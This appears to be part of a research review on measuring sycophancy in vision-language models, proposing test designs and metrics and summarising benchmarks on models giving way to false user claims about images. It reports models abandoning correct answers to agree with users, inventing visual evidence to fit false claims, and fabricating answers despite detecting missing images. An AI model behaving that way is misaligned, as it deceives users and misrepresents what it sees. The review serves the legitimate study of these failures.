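The description doesn't match LLaVA-1.5's published design. In a cross-attention layer, one sequence of vectors draws information from a separate sequence, and LLaVA-1.5 has no such layers between image and text. As *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) confirms, its language model receives the image vectors and the prompt joined into one sequence, so the words draw on the image through self-attention within that sequence. *Qwen-VL* (2023) describes a cross-attention layer in the module that compresses the image vectors before they reach the language model, but the 23% is for LLaVA.

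Thube may have patched self-attention layers and misnamed them, in which case the repairs could still be real. The label "late" is also doubtful, because the paper applies it to layers 7 and 8. According to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers in its language model and 24 in its visual encoder, so these layers come early in either one. Anyone who wants to repair the model by editing those layers, as Thube proposes, would have to check the code to find out which layers they are.

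A change from TRUE to FALSE does not show that a patch has restored information about the image, because a patch that only made the model say FALSE more often would also correct some wrong answers. Thube acknowledges a related risk, that a remedy could make models reject valid statements. Applying the same patches to true statements would show whether the model had merely become more likely to answer FALSE.

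## When a user asserts the false statement

A neutral test presents the statement "The cup is to the right of the plate" without attributing it to anyone. In ordinary use, a user often makes such a claim, either while asking the question or after getting an answer they disagree with. The model may then wrongly answer TRUE because it defers to the user. A tester can measure this effect only by changing who appears to make the claim while keeping the photograph and the statement the same.

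### Three conditions on the same items

Suppose the cup is to the left of the plate. The tester uses the same false statement in three conditions.

| Condition | What the model receives with the photograph |
|---|---|
| Neutral statement | "The cup is to the right of the plate." Answer TRUE or FALSE. |
| User belief | "I'm sure the cup is to the right of the plate", followed by the neutral item |
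| Later challenge | The neutral item and, if the model answers FALSE, "That's wrong. The cup is to the right of the plate. Answer again." |

The belief condition both repeats the false sentence and attributes it to someone, and the repetition alone might influence the model. A good control is a user message such as "I don't know whether the cup is to the right of the plate", which repeats the words without asserting them. The challenge also needs a control, because some models change their answers whenever the user repeats the question. A model that guesses would change half of its correct answers if the user wrote only "Please answer again".

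When the user asserts the same false statement that the model has to judge, the model could answer TRUE either because it defers to the user or because it tends to say yes. To separate these causes, the tester can keep the user's false assertion but ask the model to judge the true statement, "The cup is to the left of the plate". A model that defers to the user will then answer FALSE, while one that tends to say yes will still answer TRUE.

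### The rate of giving way

The rate of giving way is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong under pressure:

*G* = answers right when neutral and wrong under pressure / answers right when neutral

The incorrect agreement rate divides by all contradicted statements, while *G* leaves out those the model accepted without pressure, because the model had no correct answer to abandon. The two rates can therefore rank models differently, as in this invented example with 100 contradicted statements per model. The example assumes that answers already wrong without pressure stay wrong under it.

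| Model | Accepted when neutral | Correctly rejected when neutral | Rejections abandoned under pressure | Rate of giving way | Accepted under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 84% |
| B | 10 | 90 | 36 | 40% | 46% |

A gives way half as often as B, but it accepts far more false statements under pressure. Auditors should publish the neutral incorrect agreement rate beside *G*, along with the number of answers *G* is based on.

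Each model's *G* also rests on a different set of items, and a stronger model's set includes harder ones. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama et al., 2026) tested five models on 462 picture questions and kept, for each model, only those it answered correctly without pressure. This left from 214 questions for Mistral Small 4 to 308 for Gemini 3 Flash. When the user's wrong claim came with the question, Grok 4.2's reasoning gave way in 37.1% of responses, but in only 17.2% on the 126 questions from three of the datasets that all five models had answered correctly. The models' ranking didn't change in this case, but comparing them on shared items is safer.

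### True corrections

A model that ignores everything the user says has a *G* of zero. To avoid rewarding this, the tester should also have the user correct wrong answers. If the model answers TRUE to "The cup is to the right of the plate" when the cup is on the left, the user points out the error, and the model should change its answer to FALSE. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. A good model makes few mistakes, so this control may require harder pictures.

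*Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji et al., 2025) shows how much the control matters. It tests three ways of making LLaVA-1.5 less sycophantic: a prompt telling the model to be confident, fine-tuning on examples of standing firm, and direct preference optimization, which trains the model to prefer confident responses over sycophantic ones.

| Method | Gives way to a false claim | Accepts a true correction |
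|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 87% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning | 25% | 42% |
| Preference optimization | 5% | 2% |

After preference optimization, the model almost never gave way to false claims, but it also ignored true corrections, so the rate of giving way alone overstates the method's success. With the prompt, the model followed the user almost equally often whether the user was right or wrong. Only the fine-tuned version accepted true corrections clearly more often than false claims.

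### What the benchmarks measured

These figures come from MM-SY, a benchmark that Li and colleagues built from 1,500 questions, 150 for each of ten visual tasks, including positional reasoning. The model chooses among four options, and the user then asks it, in a suggestive, polite or strong tone, to switch to a wrong one.

The results are now mostly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 and 2024. LLaVA-1.5 agreed with the false claim in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the tone, and GPT-4V in 31% to 57%. GPT-4V and Gemini agreed most often when the tone was strong, whereas BLIP-2 agreed most often when the claim was only suggested. Repeating the claim for up to five rounds raised the rates of the three models tested by less than five percentage points. Li and colleagues found that mPLUG-Owl2 was especially prone to agreeing with false claims in positional reasoning and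 object presence tasks.

In *PENDULUM*, Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025) put the user's view in the question, whereas MM-SY tests challenges made after an answer. They wrote 2,003 questions about 751 images and asked each one neutrally, with a true hint and with a false hint. In one example, Llama 3.2 11B and Janus-Pro 7B correctly counted three football players but answered two when the user mentioned two. The images include confusing perspectives, which test depth perception, but the benchmark has no separate category for spatial relations.

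PENDULUM's "regressive sycophancy" score is the share of all questions on which a false hint turns a model's correct answer wrong. Dividing it by the model's neutral accuracy gives *G*, the share of correct answers that turn wrong. A score of 18% means a *G* of 40% for a model with 45% neutral accuracy and 20% for one with 90%.

The benchmark's overall "swing" is harder to interpret because it adds the change in accuracy after true hints to the change after false hints, regardless of direction. For example, two models might both start at 70%. One rises to 95% with true hints and isn't affected by false ones, while the other ignores true hints and falls to 45% with false ones. Both have a swing of 25 points, although only the second was misled. Reporting the two changes separately avoids this problem.

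A more recent benchmark, GasVideo-1000, uses 1,013 questions about videos. In *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) chose questions with clear visual evidence and pressed the models with flat denial, appeals to authority or emotional language. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 31.1%, and Qwen3-VL-235B's fell from 64.1% to 18.0%. The Qwen model lost more accuracy than several smaller models with about 7 billion parameters.

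Tang and colleagues define their sycophancy rate the same way as *G*, and report 54.8% for Gemini and 71.9% for Qwen. Both figures match the net fall in accuracy divided by the initial accuracy. That ratio equals *G* only if no wrong answers became right under pressure; if some did, the true rates are higher.

The models often invented evidence for their new answers. In one example, Qwen3-VL-235B gave up a correct count of objects and described the scene to match the user's false number. Invented evidence makes the error harder to notice because the video seems to confirm the user's claim. A spatial audit would benefit from saving the explanation along with the verdict and checking whether it states a false relation.

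About 93 of the questions (9.2%) concern spatial relations, so the overall rates are weak evidence about left and right. With about 60 initially correct answers in that category, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

A false claim can also appear inside the picture. Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Hijacks Vision*, added written captions to the frames of videos and compared false captions with true ones and with no caption. The true captions serve the same purpose as true corrections, since a model that rejected every caption would fail on them. Their benchmark, VisualTextTrap, has 6,057 samples and a spatial category. In one spatial example, the caption puts people on the passenger side of a car when they are getting in on the other side. (The study also uses the abbreviation SCS, but for a five-point rating of how strongly a caption conflicts with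 the video.)

On videos from LLaVA-Video, one of the paper's sources, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72.8% of the questions correctly when given false captions, and Qwen3-VL-235B answered 50.2%. These figures pool all four categories and include questions that a model might have got wrong without the false caption, so they don't measure how often the captions misled the models. Some of the paper's figures also need checking, since it gives Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on another source, VideoMME, as 28.4% in one place and 7.1% in another.

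Nobody addresses the model in these videos, so a tendency to agree with users is a poor explanation for the errors. A spatial audit could test the same false sentence separately in a caption and in the user's message. Similar error rates would suggest that the model relies on written text regardless of its source.

### Pressure before and after the answer

Islam and colleagues come closest to the three-condition design. Each model answered a question without pressure, then with a false claim in the question, and then with the same claim as a challenge to its earlier answer. The questions cover clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and social stereotypes. Even without pressure, the mathematics and stereotype questions listed the false answer as an option, but the model didn't have to judge it true or false, as it would in a neutral TRUE/FALSE item. The table shows how often initially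 correct answers changed to the user's wrong answer, averaged over five wordings of the pressure.

| Model | Claim in the question | Challenge after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.9% | 10.8% |

Claude gave in more often after it had already answered, while Grok gave in far less often. The models' ranking could therefore depend on which kind of pressure an audit uses.

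The wording of the claim also mattered. When the claim was in the question, flatly asserting the wrong answer succeeded 57.9% of the time on average, compared with about 30% when the user presented it as a belief and 24% when the user expressed strong conviction. Flat assertion still had the largest effect when Islam and colleagues tried other phrasings, but the difference between belief and conviction was not consistent. A spatial audit that words every claim as "I think" may therefore underestimate how often the model agrees with false statements.

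The study also had three language models judge whether a model's written reasoning, as well as its answer, accepted the user's false statement. Usually either both accepted it or neither did. At most 3.3% of any model's responses accepted the statement in the reasoning but still gave the correct final answer. Claude had this highest rate when the question contained the false statement, and its rate fell to 0.8% when the user challenged an earlier answer. At most 0.5% of responses reasoned correctly but then gave the user's wrong answer.

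Islam and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning determined its answer, using questions on which the model had accepted the user's claim under all five wordings. They kept the claim but replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure. The model then answered correctly in 79.2% of cases on mathematical figures and 31.4% on pathology images. It may have simply followed the restored reasoning to the answer without checking the image again. Zhang found that, on spatial questions, models often follow a relation they have already written even when the image contradicts it.

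### Do models register the contradiction?

A model that agrees with the false statement might detect that the image contradicts the user and suppress this in its answer, or its reading of the image might be too uncertain to outweigh the user's claim. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) offers evidence that models can detect a problem and answer as if it weren't there, though its experiment involves no user pressure. The experiment gave nine open models black images in place of photographs and asked questions that would normally require the photographs.

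To test whether a model detected that the picture was missing, they first measured whether sentences such as "The image is completely black" became much more probable. They then measured how much the black image changed the model's output probabilities. Finally, they checked whether the model refused to answer or made something up. In 28.1% of all 9,000 cases, and 25.1% of those with spatial questions, the model passed both probability tests but still invented an answer.

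In the same study, a simple classifier detected black images from each model's internal state with at least 99% accuracy, so the invented answers weren't due to a failure to detect the missing picture. Human readers examined 25 of these answers and found that 20 gave no sign that anything was wrong with the image. Pixtral-12B followed this pattern in 71.8% of cases, but Qwen3-VL-32B in only 0.9%.

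The overall figure ranges from 14.7% to 35.8% across reasonable cut-offs for how much the output has to change. Earlier versions of the paper gave 75.9%, because their last test counted refusals as invented answers. Hong and Quan corrected this and withdrew their claim that the pattern dominates. They also point out that a model can detect that an image is missing without detecting the evidence that answers the question. A black picture differs from a photograph almost everywhere, whereas moving the cup from left to right may change the picture only slightly.

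Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026), in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, argue for uncertainty. They gave four models chest X-rays with reports that didn't match, and asked whether the image supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. No model ever answered that the image contradicted the report. A classifier trained on the models' internal states could distinguish mismatched from matched pairs, but only weakly, with an AUC of about 0.65. (AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random mismatched pair above a random matched one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

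They then tried to bring out a hidden contradiction in InternVL2-8B. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal states for mismatched and matched pairs, and added increasing amounts of this difference while the model answered. "Inconclusive" rose from 8.5% to 16.9% of answers, but "contradicts" stayed at zero. Without the inconclusive option, the model chose "contradicts" for at most 3.0% of mismatched pairs, compared with 1.3% of matched ones.

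These results are strong evidence against a clear but unexpressed "contradicts" verdict in InternVL2-8B, but weaker evidence that the model was uncertain. An undecided model with no preference between the two remaining answers should choose "contradicts" about half the time. InternVL2-8B almost never did, so it must also have leaned heavily towards "supports". Qwen2-VL answered "supports" for at least 99% of mismatched pairs and hardly ever hedged. Between 61% and 79% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's outputs contained no readable verdict. Without a check that the models could read the X-rays, a lack of medical ability could explain the results.

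The two studies can both be right, because one concerns a missing image, which is easy to detect, and the other concerns a subtle mismatch between an image and a medical report.

### Results that could separate the explanations

Spatial statements allow a better test because a tester can first confirm that the model detects the relation. To pass this check, the model should answer the neutral left-or-right question correctly in both orders and after the objects swap places. The table shows what each explanation predicts when a user then asserts the false relation.

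| Test | Registers the contradiction and suppresses it | Becomes unsure of the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Compare clear pictures with difficult ones | Gives way about equally often on both | Gives way mostly on difficult ones |
| Offer "can't tell" as an answer | Still agrees with the user | Often chooses "can't tell" |
| After it agrees, ask it to list the objects from left to right | Gives the correct order | Often gives the wrong order |

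The listing task is the most informative because it doesn't require the model to contradict the user directly. If the model wrongly answers TRUE but then gives a correct list, it could still use the spatial relation. If the list consistently matches the user's false claim, the claim may have changed how the model reads the picture, or the model may be staying consistent with its own last answer. Asking for the list after the user's claim but before the verdict would help distinguish these two explanations.

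Existing behavioural results are mixed. In GasVideo-1000, an instruction to rely on the video reduced how often Gemini 3 Pro gave way from 54.8% to 8.7%, so the correct answer was usually still available to it. The same approach reduced Qwen3-VL-235B's rate only from 71.9% to 64.0%. Without cases where the user's correction is true, these figures don't show whether Gemini used the video better or just accepted fewer corrections of any kind. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, sound reasoning rarely came before a wrong answer. This is evidence against suppression of the correct answer at the last step, although a model's written reasoning may leave out information it has registered.

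The medical findings are a poor guide to how often models accept false spatial statements. Reading an X-ray takes specialist knowledge, but Song and colleagues found five VLMs that made no left-right errors on simple drawings. The reports also came from a retrieval system instead of a user, and the four models are from 2023 and 2024. Even with the same models and the same kind of pressure, rates vary widely between subjects. When the false claim came with the question, Islam and colleagues found that models gave in to it in their reasoning in 63.6% of responses about pathology and 15.9% of those about stereotypes.

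The pathology result may partly carry over to spatial statements, because judging whether a cup is left of a plate, like answering many yes/no questions about pathology images, takes little step-by-step derivation. Restoring a model's correct reasoning might therefore help less with spatial statements than it did with mathematics, but this would need to be tested on spatial items.
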